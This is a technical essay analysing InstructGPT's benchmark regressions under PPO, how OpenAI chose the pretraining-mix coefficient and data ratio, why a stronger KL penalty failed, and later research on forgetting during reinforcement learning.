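On DROP, most of the zero-shot loss seems to come from the style of the model's answers rather than from lost ability. The PPO-ptx model was 12.3 points behind GPT-3 without examples and 1.9 behind with them. Four passages in a prompt can hardly teach a model to read and count, so it must have already had most of that ability. The pattern is even clearer in OpenAI's SFT baseline, which had no reinforcement learning. At 175B, it scored 15.79 without examples, far below GPT-3's 27.53, and 35.85 with them, slightly above GPT-3's 35.27.

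The labelers' answers are a plausible source of this style. Their answers to customers' prompts had a median length of 39 tokens, while a typical DROP answer is a number, a name or a phrase such as "25 to 44". A model that has learned to answer as the labelers did will often write a sentence where a few words would do. Halving the F1 of every answer GPT-3 gave would lower its zero-shot score from 27.5 to about 14, and the three kinds of fine-tuned 175B model all scored between 13 and 16. This does not prove that style caused the whole drop, but wordiness of the kind found in the 2023 experiment would be enough to produce it.

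If so, the low recovered share on zero-shot DROP is weaker evidence against the pretraining term than it seems. The term preserves the model's ability to predict ordinary text, but there is no obvious reason for it to shorten answers to direct questions. Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts would still reward full sentences.

The same argument works less well for plain PPO. Solved examples narrowed its gap to GPT-3 from 14.5 to 7.5 points on DROP, but only from 20.6 to 17.8 on SQuADv2. The plain PPO model may have become worse at reading, or it may have kept writing full sentences despite the examples. The latter would also be a loss for users who supply examples to get answers in a certain format. The pretraining term closed the few-shot gap on SQuADv2 entirely, so it fixed whichever problem was responsible.

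SQuADv2 scores are also hard to interpret because half the questions are unanswerable. A model that responds to one of these with "The passage does not say" instead of the requested "Not in background" has correctly recognized that the question is unanswerable, but it gets an F1 of only 29 because the scoring program compares words and the two answers share only "not". A model that never abstains can get at most about 50 points, the same as one that always abstains. The mid-40s scores that both kinds of reinforcement learning model got at 1.3B and 6B without examples could therefore come from a model that reads poorly and abstains on almost every question, or from one that reads very well but never abstains.

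To score well above 50, a model must abstain on some questions and answer others correctly. With examples, the 175B plain PPO model scored only 51.95, while the PPO-ptx model scored 69.93. Ouyang and colleagues do not report separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, so part of this recovery may come from the model using the requested phrase again.

For translation, a difference in format is a weaker explanation. The few-shot prompt includes 15 sentence pairs, which make it clear that the answer should be one English sentence, yet plain PPO's loss was almost as large with them (13.4 points) as without them (14.8). Word choice could still play a part. For the French sentence about being paid decently but not extravagantly, "I earn a decent salary, though nothing lavish" would be a good translation that shares hardly any word sequences with the obvious one. A model trained to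 please labelers might paraphrase more freely in this way. But it would have to do so very often to lose a third of its BLEU score, so some of the loss probably reflects worse translation.

The Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) also points to real losses. The model has to name the person or thing that a pronoun refers to, and OpenAI accepted any answer that contained the right name, so wordiness should not lower the score. Plain PPO still lowered the 175B model's few-shot score from 83 correct answers out of 104 to 68, while the PPO-ptx model got 82.

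OpenAI released its models' answers on the tasks that required writing, so a researcher could resolve much of this by rescoring those answers for recall or having people judge them.

### Why HellaSwag gained the most

HellaSwag avoids these problems because the model doesn't have to write anything. It is also the only one of the four benchmarks where the PPO-ptx model beat GPT-3 at every size, with and without examples. The lead at 1.3B could be due to chance, but it grows with model size.

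Ouyang and colleagues do not explain this result, but the way they score HellaSwag may account for it. They count the ending with the highest average log probability per token as the model's choice, and the pretraining term raises the same kind of log probability for ordinary text. PPO-ptx therefore trains the model on very nearly the quantity that HellaSwag measures, whereas for DROP or translation the model has to turn its predictions into an answer of the right form. This is an inference from the two formulas, and OpenAI ran no experiment that would confirm it.

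The inference explains the recovery better than it explains the lead over GPT-3. The PPO-ptx model processed at most about 4 billion tokens of pretraining text during reinforcement learning, while GPT-3 had already been trained on hundreds of billions. That much extra training seems unlikely to add almost 3 points by itself. Fine-tuning alone does not explain the lead either, since the 175B SFT and plain PPO models both scored below GPT-3. Something about combining pretraining text with fine-tuning helped, but it cannot be identified from the published scores.

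### Results on the other tasks

Four more tasks from the same table fill in the picture at 175B. Each group of scores again gives GPT-3, plain PPO and PPO-ptx.

| Task | Questions | Zero-shot scores | Few-shot scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC (F1) | 7,306 | 42.55 / 34.52 / 41.60 | 45.38 / 36.00 / 46.99 |
| RTE (accuracy) | 277 | 56.3 / 70.4 / 66.8 | 61.4 / 71.1 / 76.5 |
| SST (accuracy) | 872 | 89.8 / 92.0 / 90.0 | 94.4 / 94.4 / 93.8 |
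| WSC (accuracy) | 104 | 74.0 / 68.3 / 73.1 | 79.8 / 65.4 / 78.8 |

QuAC is a reading test whose questions form a conversation about a passage. Plain PPO lost 8 to 9 points on it, although OpenAI does not list it among the benchmarks with notable regressions. PPO-ptx recovered 88% of that loss zero-shot and 117% few-shot, similar to its results on SQuADv2.

RTE tests whether a model can tell if a conclusion follows from a passage. For example, one passage describes a magnetic levitation train as technically ready for commercial use, and the model must decide whether this means the train is in commercial use. Random guessing would get about half of the questions right, and GPT-3 did little better than that without examples. Plain PPO raised its score by 14 points. Training on human feedback evidently helped here, perhaps because it made the model treat the question as something to answer.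 There was no loss for the pretraining term to recover, and adding it lowered the score in one setting and raised it in the other.

On SST, which asks whether a snippet from a film review is positive or negative, all three models did about equally well.

WSC is so small that each question is worth almost one percentage point. Chance could easily move a score by 8 points in either direction, so the zero-shot differences of 5 or 6 points mean little. The few-shot drop of 15 questions is more convincing, but it isn't strong evidence by itself.

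The table also has rows for two summarization tasks, one with news articles and one with Reddit posts. The two rows are identical to three decimal places for all twelve models, so someone presumably copied one over the other. Since there is no way to tell which row is correct, neither is usable.

### Which stage of training caused the losses

In the same table, the 175B models' few-shot SQuADv2 scores were 69.75 for GPT-3, 65.90 for the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model and 51.95 for the plain PPO model. SFT appears to account for a loss of about 4 points and reinforcement learning for another 14, though this split may not be reliable.

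The sum is invalid because the SFT model in the table is the 16-pass baseline. Reinforcement learning started from a two-pass model, and the table has no scores for that model.

At 1.3B, it would be a serious mistake to read the scores of GPT-3, the SFT baseline and the plain PPO model as successive stages of training. They scored 58.86, 46.62 and 48.11 on few-shot SQuADv2, so that reading would mean that SFT did all of the damage and reinforcement learning repaired a little of it. Ouyang and colleagues also tracked 1.3B models through PPO-ptx training, in runs twice the usual length. On both SQuADv2 and DROP, these models started with better scores than GPT-3 and fell slightly below it during training. The model from which reinforcement learning started therefore seems to have lost nothing on either benchmark, which would make reinforcement learning responsible for all of the plain PPO model's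 losses.

The reward model did little to prevent lower scores on these tasks, even though OpenAI had built it from a 6B GPT-3 already fine-tuned on several public datasets, including DROP and QuAC. (Reward models built from other starting models gave similar results.) Plain PPO still lowered the 175B model's scores on DROP and QuAC.

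## Choosing the coefficient and the amount of pretraining text

Before training the final PPO-ptx models, OpenAI had to choose two numbers. The pretraining coefficient, γ, determines how strongly the pretraining term influences the policy. The pretraining data ratio determines how much text is used for each estimate of that term's gradient. OpenAI chose both by trial and error, mostly on the 1.3B model because it took less compute to train.

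### The sweep of γ

To choose γ, OpenAI trained several 1.3B-parameter models with values from about 1 to 100. It measured each model's F1 on DROP and SQuADv2, and its validation reward, which is the reward model's average score for the policy's answers to held-out prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues report that a pretraining coefficient, γ, of 20 or more recovered the lost performance on both benchmarks. Some tasks were more sensitive to γ than others. The validation reward fell as γ rose, but only slightly near the value OpenAI picked. People's Likert ratings of the answers hardly depended on the exact value of γ, so they were little help in choosing it.

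Raising the coefficient to at least 20 improved benchmark results but lowered the reward. OpenAI chose 27.8, a little above that threshold, for all three model sizes.

The recovery at γ ≥ 20 was almost certainly in few-shot scores. The final 1.3B PPO-ptx model recovered most of the few-shot losses on these two benchmarks but practically none of the zero-shot losses. If OpenAI had chosen γ by zero-shot scores, it might have picked a different value or found that no value worked.

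### Where 27.8 comes from

Ouyang and colleagues do not explain why the coefficient is 27.8 rather than, say, 25 or 30. The likely reason is that it was a point on a grid. Researchers who do not know the right scale for a setting often try values separated by a constant factor. Ten such values from 10 to 100 are

$$10,\ 12.9,\ 16.7,\ 21.5,\ 27.8,\ 35.9,\ 46.4,\ 59.9,\ 77.4,\ 100$$

and the fifth is 10 to the power 13/9, or 27.8. The same spacing all the way down to 1 would give 19 values.

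OpenAI's learning rates fit this explanation. Ouyang and colleagues write that they spaced the rates evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵. The two other rates they mention, 3.74 × 10⁻⁶ and 8.05 × 10⁻⁶, match, to within rounding, the second and fourth of seven values on such a scale.

If the guess about γ is right, 27.8 suggests more precision than the experiment had. The neighboring values on the grid are 21.5 and 35.9, so OpenAI would have had no evidence that 27.8 was better than 25 or 30. The guess would also explain the threshold of "20", because 16.7 would have been too low and 21.5 high enough.

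### Tuning on two of the reported benchmarks

OpenAI relied throughout on SQuADv2 and DROP, which Ouyang and colleagues call "the datasets we used for testing". It added pretraining text because scores on these datasets fell in early experiments. It then used them to choose γ and to compare the pretraining term with a larger KL penalty, and it reported them among the benchmarks on which PPO-ptx had succeeded.

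This is a problem because scores depend partly on luck. If someone tries ten coefficients and keeps the one with the best score, that score will tend to be a little too high, even if all ten are equally good. With about 10,000 questions per benchmark, a model's score varies with the choice of questions by a standard deviation of roughly half a point. The best score among ten equally good models would then be about 0.8 points too high on average. Random differences between training runs could add to this error.

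A bias of that size matters little for SQuADv2, where the pretraining term raised the 1.3B model's few-shot score by 10.2 points, but more for DROP, where the gain was only 2.3 points. The 175B model gained 18 points on SQuADv2 and 5.6 on DROP. OpenAI chose γ using the 1.3B model, so any luck in that choice should carry over only partly to the 175B results.

HellaSwag and French-to-English translation are fairer tests because the published sweep didn't include them. The pretraining term raised the 175B model's few-shot scores by 6.1 percentage points on HellaSwag and 10.2 BLEU points on translation, so its benefit is not an artifact of tuning. The pretraining term also raised the QuAC score by 11 points. QuAC wasn't in the sweep either, but it is too similar to SQuADv2 to be a very independent check.

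Tuning γ on two reading tests may have left results on other tasks worse than they could have been. At 1.3B parameters, PPO-ptx recovered 62% of the drop in few-shot translation performance. Since tasks differed in their sensitivity to γ, a larger coefficient might have recovered more, but OpenAI published no graph of translation scores against γ.

### One value for three model sizes

Ouyang and colleagues write that 27.8 "seems to work well across model sizes", but the sweep they show covers only the 1.3B model. The evidence for the larger models is their good final scores, which show that 27.8 was workable at 175B but not that it was the best value.

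The largest model may have needed a higher coefficient. Plain PPO lowered its few-shot SQuADv2 score by 17.8 points, compared with 10 or 11 for the smaller models. With γ = 27.8, it regained all of these points, but only about three quarters of its losses on DROP and translation. A higher coefficient might have recovered the rest while reducing reward further, or it might only have reduced reward.

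OpenAI probably didn't run a larger sweep because training took so much computation. One 175B PPO-ptx run took 60 petaflop/s-days, so ten would have taken 600, about a sixth of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI also tried only two learning rates for the 175B models, citing compute constraints.

### How much text to use per episode

OpenAI also varied the pretraining data ratio, which is the number of pretraining examples per reinforcement learning episode, while keeping γ constant. The table gives the number of pretraining examples per update for minibatches of 64 episodes, the minibatch size used to train the final models.

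| Data ratio | Pretraining examples per update | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | The loss on pretraining text often rose during training |
| 8 | 512 | Training took twice as long as without pretraining text |
| 32 | 2,048 | Likert scores were better in preliminary experiments, but training took several times longer |

Ouyang and colleagues describe the benefit of more pretraining data as a better estimate of the gradient, which implies that the code averages the gradients over examples instead of adding them up. If so, going from four examples per episode to eight makes the direction of the pretraining gradient more accurate without changing its expected size. Adding up the gradients would double the expected size.

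Using more pretraining texts per update reduces the random error in the gradient without changing its average, just as polling four times as many people halves the sampling error without changing the share who support a candidate. In an invented example, the average pretraining gradient for some parameter is 0.01, and the gradients of individual texts vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.32. Multiplying by the coefficient of 27.8 makes the average pull on the parameter 0.28. The random error in that pull is 0.56 with 256 texts, 0.39 with 512 and 0.20 with 2,048. With 256 texts, the error is twice as large as the average pull, so many updates will move the parameter the wrong way, while with 2,048 texts most will move it the right way.

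Over thousands of updates these errors partly cancel, so a noisy gradient can still work. But noise also changes the model at random, and random changes to a well-trained model usually make its predictions worse. The optimizer, Adam, also takes smaller steps for parameters whose recent gradients have been large, whether those gradients are mostly signal or mostly noise. A noisy pretraining gradient can therefore shrink the useful part of every step, including the part that comes from the reward. This might explain why the loss on pretraining text rose at a ratio of 4, and why labelers seemed to like the answers better at a ratio of 32, even though changing γ had made no clear difference to their ratings. OpenAI did not test this explanation and published no figures for either result.

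OpenAI called the ratio of 8 a middle ground between training speed and loss on pretraining text. Going from 8 to 32 would have halved the noise but required four times as much text.

OpenAI made a similar compromise on minibatch size. In human evaluations of 1.3B models, minibatches of 32 episodes did slightly better than minibatches of 64, but OpenAI used 64 because the larger minibatches made better use of its hardware. This choice also affected the pretraining gradient. With 8 pretraining examples per episode, an update on 32 episodes would have included only 256 pretraining examples, though there would have been twice as many updates.

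### What the extra text cost

If every pretraining example filled the context window of 2,048 tokens, a full run at a ratio of 8 used about 4.2 billion tokens of pretraining text. Training the 175B model on that text would have taken roughly 51 of the run's 60 petaflop/s-days, or 85%.

This looks inconsistent with the finding that the pretraining text only doubled the training time. If it accounted for 85% of the operations, removing it should have made training more than six times faster. But operations and hours are different things. The policy has to generate its answers one token at a time, which leaves much of a processor's capacity idle, while it can process all the tokens of an existing text at once. The reinforcement learning part of each step can therefore take half the time with a small share of the arithmetic. (If the pretraining examples were shorter than 2,048 tokens, their share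 of the arithmetic was also smaller.)

When OpenAI announced the models, it wrote that it had mixed in "a small fraction of the original data" used to train GPT-3. This is accurate, since the 4.2 billion tokens it mixed in are 1.4% of the about 300 billion used to train GPT-3. The 300 billion figure follows from GPT-3's training compute of 3,640 petaflop/s-days, at six operations per parameter for each token. The 1.4% is also consistent with OpenAI's statement in the announcement that its training procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

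During the reinforcement learning stage, the policy processed far more of GPT-3's old training data than of customers' prompts and the answers to them. Customers' prompts averaged 166 tokens, so 256,000 of them contain about 42 million tokens, a hundredth as many as the pretraining text. The answers add to this, but most were probably short as well.

The alignment tax, broadly defined, includes extra computing power as well as lost benchmark performance. PPO-ptx recovered benchmark scores by doubling the length of the reinforcement learning stage, so it lowered one part of the tax and raised another. This was a good trade for OpenAI because that stage was much shorter than pretraining. It would be a worse one for a developer whose reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total computation.

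### Training for longer

OpenAI did three double-length runs of the 1.3B PPO-ptx model, each lasting 512,000 episodes. The runs used different random seeds, which change things like the order of the prompts and the sampling of answers. DROP and SQuADv2 scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

The high starting point may come from the labelers' prompts. OpenAI asked labelers to write some of these as an instruction with several solved examples, so supervised fine-tuning gave the model practice with few-shot prompts before reinforcement learning began.

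In these runs, PPO-ptx's few-shot scores on the two benchmarks started high and declined during training, and the pretraining term kept the decline small. The scores did not fall and then rise again, so "recovered" here means only that a PPO-ptx model ends training with higher scores than a plain PPO model.

The value γ = 27.8 is therefore suitable for a run of about 256,000 episodes, and a developer who trains for longer cannot assume that it will keep scores near those of the original model. OpenAI had little reason to go further, since it found that longer PPO-ptx training did not help the 1.3B model. The published graph does not make clear whether the decline would have leveled off, because its episode axis is logarithmic and the second half of the run takes up only about a tenth of the width.

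### Coefficients in other codebases

Other developers have used much smaller coefficients than OpenAI's, or none. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University trained a 7B model with separate scores for helpfulness and harmfulness. They followed InstructGPT's procedure, including the extra likelihood term, and used coefficients of 8, 2 and 1 in three successive rounds. They also changed the learning rate schedule and several other settings between rounds, so their results don't isolate the effect of lowering the coefficient.

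Their coefficient also applied to a different kind of text. They could not get the data used to pretrain their model, so they used the Alpaca dataset, which has 52,000 instructions with answers, and raised the likelihood of the answers only. The model they started from had already been fine-tuned on this dataset, so its gradients on those answers would have been small at first. The gradients also pulled the model toward its fine-tuned behavior more than toward its pretrained behavior.

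Some current libraries leave the term out by default. The pretraining coefficient in OpenDILab's *ppo trainer* is 0 unless the user changes it, though the library does use InstructGPT's decay rate of 0.992 for its running average of the policy's parameters. The group of PPO settings in OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* covers advantages and the KL penalty but has no pretraining coefficient.

| Source | Pretraining coefficient | Text it applies to | KL weight |
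|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 27.8 | GPT-3's training data | 0.02 |
| Dai and colleagues | 8, then 2, then 1 | Answers in the Alpaca dataset | 0.1 |
| OpenDILab | 0 by default | The user's choice | 0.001 by default |

Codebases differ in whether they sum or average over tokens, so the same coefficient can give the extra text a different weight. Dai and colleagues average the PPO loss over an answer's tokens, while the sample code in RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* sums the tokens' log probabilities. The table therefore doesn't show that OpenAI gave the extra text 28 times as much weight as Dai and colleagues did in their last round.

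Users can often change the effective weight of a fixed pretraining coefficient by adjusting other settings, without thinking about the pretraining term. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a guide to that library's training parameters, lists the method of combining token losses as one such setting, with an average over tokens as the default. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists a similar option and another that rescales rewards by their standard deviation across a batch.

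The KL weight also differs between codebases. Swift, another training library, uses 0.05 by default, and the values in the table span a factor of 100. A policy under a weak KL penalty can move further from its starting point, so it may need more weight on the pretraining text to keep the same abilities.

OpenAI's data ratio is no easier to transfer than its coefficient. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) describes a training system from Microsoft whose benchmark recipe uses prompts and answers of 256 tokens each. At OpenAI's ratio of eight pretraining texts per prompt-answer pair, texts of 2,048 tokens would add 32 tokens of pretraining text for every token of prompt or answer. Cutting the texts to 512 tokens would reduce this to 8, but each text would then contribute less information to the gradient, and the policy would not be trained on long passages.

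To reproduce OpenAI's balance between the PPO and pretraining gradients in another codebase, a developer would need to know how large each gradient was in OpenAI's runs, which OpenAI did not publish. The practical alternative is to repeat the search on a small model, trying coefficients spaced by a constant factor and tracking both the reward and the loss on held-out pretraining text. Including zero-shot prompts and setting some benchmarks aside until the coefficient is fixed would improve on OpenAI's search.

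## Why a stronger KL penalty did not do the same job

PPO already had a KL penalty, weighted by β, that limits how far the policy drifts. Raising β would have been simpler than adding pretraining text because it needs no extra data and no second gradient. OpenAI tried this on the 1.3B model, but reward fell a lot and benchmark performance did not fully recover.

### The sweep of β

Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 0 and trained models with values of β spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The highest was 2.0, which is 100 times the default. They used the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference model, so the penalty pulled the policy directly toward the model whose scores they wanted back. F1 on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the validation reward dropped sharply when β was large. Using the SFT starting model as the reference gave similar results. (The finding may not be universal, since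 Alibaba's Qwen team later reported that the KL penalty was enough on some benchmarks.)

A β of 2.0 makes the penalty very strong. Making a single token ten times as likely as it was under the reference model subtracts 4.6 points from the reward, compared with about 0.05 at the default β. Few changes to an answer could improve the reward enough to offset that, so the fall in reward is unsurprising.

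The KL penalty was still necessary with the pretraining term. Likert scores were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. This makes sense if the two terms prevent different problems. Raising the likelihood of web text does little to stop over-optimization of the reward model, while the KL penalty discourages it by acting on the model's answers.

### What each term averages over

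The KL penalty averages over the policy's answers to customers' prompts, while the pretraining term averages over GPT-3's training text. Writing both as KL divergences makes them easier to compare.

For a prompt *x*, the penalty (before multiplying by β) is on average

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

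For the pretraining term, let *p* be the distribution that the training text comes from. Adding and subtracting log *p*(*x*) gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log \pi(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log p(x) - \log \pi(x)] = -H(p) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

*H*(*p*) is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is. Training the policy cannot change *H*(*p*), so maximizing the expected log-likelihood is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the data to the policy.

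KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Lambert explains that the forward divergence is computed on samples from the target distribution, while the reverse divergence is computed on samples from the policy. The pretraining term minimizes a forward divergence, and the KL penalty is a reverse one.

Suppose there is a kind of text that never appears in customers' prompts or in the answers to them. At some point in this text, the right next token has a probability of 0.7 in the data. GPT-3 had learned this, but reinforcement learning has since moved the policy's probability down to 0.2. Nothing rewarded that change. It happened because the same parameters also produce the answers to customers. Treating all other tokens as one alternative, the forward divergence is

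$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.8} \approx 0.88 - 0.29 \approx 0.58 \text{ nats}$$

The expected log-likelihood of each such token has fallen from −0.61 to −1.19 nats (the unit of information when the logarithms are natural), so the pretraining term now pushes the right token's probability back up. The KL penalty has not changed, because the policy never writes this kind of text during training. Raising β a hundredfold, to 2.0, doesn't help, because this text still adds nothing to the penalty.

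In this example, the direction of the divergence makes little difference. The reverse divergence for the same token is 0.53 nats, so a reverse KL penalty would have penalized the change if OpenAI had computed it on web text.

Two recent results connect this quantity to forgetting. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if a model has fully learned a task, the later rise in its prediction loss on that task equals the expected KL divergence between its old and new predictions on the task's data. In the example, the loss rises by exactly the 0.58 nats computed above.

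Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive a limit on how much performance a model can lose on an old task:

$$|\text{change in average reward}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\, \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{new}})}$$

*B* is the range of possible rewards and *H* (here not the entropy) is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. The divergence is a per-token average over the old task's prompts and the old model's answers to them. For a one-token answer worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong, a divergence of 0.58 limits the loss to 0.54. The actual loss in the example is 0.5, because a model that samples its answers is now right 20% of the time instead of 70%. A divergence measured on customers' prompts does not guarantee a limit on the loss in reading or translation unless the two kinds of prompt are very similar.

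### When the direction matters

The direction of the divergence matters more when the policy stops giving answers that the reference model would often give. Suppose GPT-3 would answer a customer's question with a short phrase half the time and a full sentence the other half, and the trained policy writes a full sentence 99% of the time. The reverse divergence between the two models is 0.64 nats, while the forward divergence is 1.61. If the policy never writes a short phrase, the forward divergence becomes infinite, but the reverse divergence rises only to 0.69.

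At the default β, that maximum lowers the reward by 0.014 points. So if the reward model scores full sentences even slightly higher than short phrases, the policy can drop short phrases with almost no penalty. This could have contributed to the wordy answers that seem to have lowered zero-shot DROP scores.

*ARMOR* (2026), a study of how to stabilize reinforcement learning for language models, makes the same criticism of reverse KL penalties. These penalties discourage a policy from giving answers that are unlikely under the reference model, but not from omitting answers that are likely under it. In the study's experiments, policies collapsed onto a narrow set of solutions, and performance fell while the forward divergence grew. A β of 1.0 penalized every kind of change and left the policy too little room to improve, much as OpenAI's largest values did.

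### What a very large β leaves unexplained

This account has a gap. The KL penalty cannot measure changes on web text, but a large enough β should stop the policy from changing much at all, and a model that doesn't change can't forget. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty has a known formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If one answer scores a point higher than another, this ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the first over the second by exp(1/β). At β = 0.02, the factor is about 5 × 10²¹, so the policy picks the higher-scoring answer almost regardless of what the reference model prefers. At β = 2.0, the factor is only 1.65. The ideal policy would then answer customers much as GPT-3 does, and it is hard to see why learning to do that should damage reading comprehension.

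Ouyang and colleagues conclude from the sweep that the pretraining data is critical, but they don't explain why the largest values of β failed. At least three hypotheses could explain it.

One explanation is that the starting model and the reference model were different. Training began from the SFT model, but the penalty pulled toward GPT-3. A large β therefore pushed the policy to answer customers as GPT-3 would, rather than keeping it close to where it started. The penalty was also computed only on answers the policy itself produced. GPT-3 often responds to an instruction with more instructions, and if the SFT model almost never does this, training has few chances to bring the behavior back. The policy could change a lot as it moved toward GPT-3 without regaining GPT-3's other abilities. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the results were similar when the SFT model was the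 reference and the penalty started at zero.

Another possible reason is noise in the penalty. The training code estimates it from sampled answers, and a rare token can have a very large log-ratio. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) warns that such samples make KL estimates noisy and can destabilize training. At β = 2.0, a token that has become 1,000 times as likely changes the reward by 13.8 points, compared with 0.14 at the default.

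Adam's rescaling of gradients could make this worse, because it keeps the parameters moving even when the gradient is mostly noise. Over 4,000 updates, steps in random directions still move the parameters about as far as 63 steps in a straight line. The penalty would correct only the movements that change answers to customers. The result would be some forgetting with little gain in reward, as happened in the sweep at high values of β.

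The SFT model might also have lost some ability before reinforcement learning began, in which case staying close to it would not restore that ability. This seems less likely because the double-length PPO-ptx runs started from the same kind of SFT model and scored above GPT-3 at first.

Training a policy with the penalty but without the reward model's score would help separate these explanations, since any remaining drop in performance could not come from optimizing for reward. Measuring the policy's loss on pretraining text throughout the β sweep would also help, but OpenAI published neither result.

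### Later evidence that reinforcement learning forgets little

More recent research seems to conflict with InstructGPT's results. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt instead of using a value function. The paper trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on math, chemistry questions and software tool use. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and there was no KL penalty. With GRPO, the model improved on each new task while its scores on older benchmarks, including HellaSwag, hardly changed. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but caused much more forgetting.

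The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on prompts from the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the experiments with language models. The reverse divergence explained 93% in the image experiment.

If this relationship were a general law, the KL penalty should have worked well for OpenAI, because it limits divergence on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues cite InstructGPT as evidence that a KL penalty reduces forgetting, but OpenAI's sweep offers limited support for that claim at best.

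Even if KL divergence predicts forgetting, penalizing it may not be a good way to control forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0). They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles, then measured how much performance fell on other tasks. Removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. An 8B Llama model trained on general knowledge lost 38.5 points on other tasks with SFT and none with GRPO. The researchers attribute GRPO's low forgetting to on-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it has just generated.

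Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. When they trained a 1B Llama model on general knowledge, one version of SFT lost 34.6 points with a divergence of 39.3, while another lost only 28.9 points despite a larger divergence of 48.4.

Other tests have given mixed results:

- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six data points for each combination of model and task.
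- *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found no association under GRPO. Performance on the earlier task stayed stable there, so there was little forgetting to predict.
- *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looked inside a 3B Qwen model and found that reinforcement learning disrupted fewer of its existing circuits than SFT did. It suggests that this may help explain forgetting where the divergence between outputs does not.

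### Why InstructGPT lost so much more

In InstructGPT, reinforcement learning was often more damaging than SFT. The table shows how far the 175B models' few-shot scores moved from GPT-3's.

| Benchmark | SFT baseline | Plain PPO |
|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | −3.9 | −17.8 |
| DROP (F1) | +0.6 | −7.5 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | −5.0 | −3.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | −4.9 | −13.4 |

The SFT baseline trained on about 208,000 examples in total over its 16 passes, so its run was not much shorter than PPO's 256,000 episodes. Plain PPO did not start from this baseline, but the pattern is still nearly the opposite of the one in the 2025 papers.

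The length of reinforcement learning probably doesn't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues went through as many as 13,000 prompts twice, training on five answers per prompt each time. That is up to 130,000 answers, about half of OpenAI's total.

The reward is a more promising explanation. In the 2025 experiments, an answer was either right or wrong. Once every answer to a prompt is right, GRPO's reward no longer changes the policy on that prompt. A reward model's score has no such ceiling, so PPO can keep changing the policy long after its answers are good. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward and under certain other conditions, policy-gradient training finds the policy closest to the original model among those that earn full reward. With a reward model, there is usually no large set of equally good policies, and at β = 0.02 the best one may be very far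 from the original model.

Distance also matters in the simulations by Chen and colleagues, which represent old knowledge and a new task as two peaks in a probability distribution. Reinforcement learning begins to erode the old peak when the new one is far from where the policy starts. Turning a model that continues web pages into one that answers customers is arguably a bigger change than teaching arithmetic puzzles to a model that already follows instructions. The Llama and Qwen models already followed instructions before anyone measured their forgetting, whereas OpenAI compared its models with the original GPT-3.

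The mix of prompts may also have contributed. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can preserve old behavior, but that small batches may by chance contain no examples of it. Updates on those batches then in effect optimize only for the new behavior. Something similar could happen with OpenAI's prompts. If 2.6% of the prompts ask about a supplied text, about 18% of minibatches of 64 contain none, and translation from French is probably rarer still.

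Reinforcement learning can also cause substantial forgetting, even with right-or-wrong rewards. Luo and colleagues trained models that read both images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. With GRPO and no KL penalty, a 4B model averaged 59.3% across the tasks when tested just after learning each one, but 48.5% by the end of the sequence. With the penalty, the averages were 58.7% and 52.2%. The penalty did not protect consistently across three model sizes, and it always made the models learn new tasks less well. Luo and colleagues blame the same mismatch that OpenAI faced, where the penalty uses prompts from the current task but the forgetting happens on earlier ones.

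A KL penalty can work much better when it is computed on pretraining data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on general web text and fine-tuned it on math. Penalizing the forward KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on pretraining text reduced forgetting the most. Ordinary next-token training on the same text, which is what PPO-ptx does, came a close second. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show that the method would have prevented forgetting in OpenAI's PPO runs, but they suggest that the choice of text for the penalty was a bigger problem than the use of a KL penalty.

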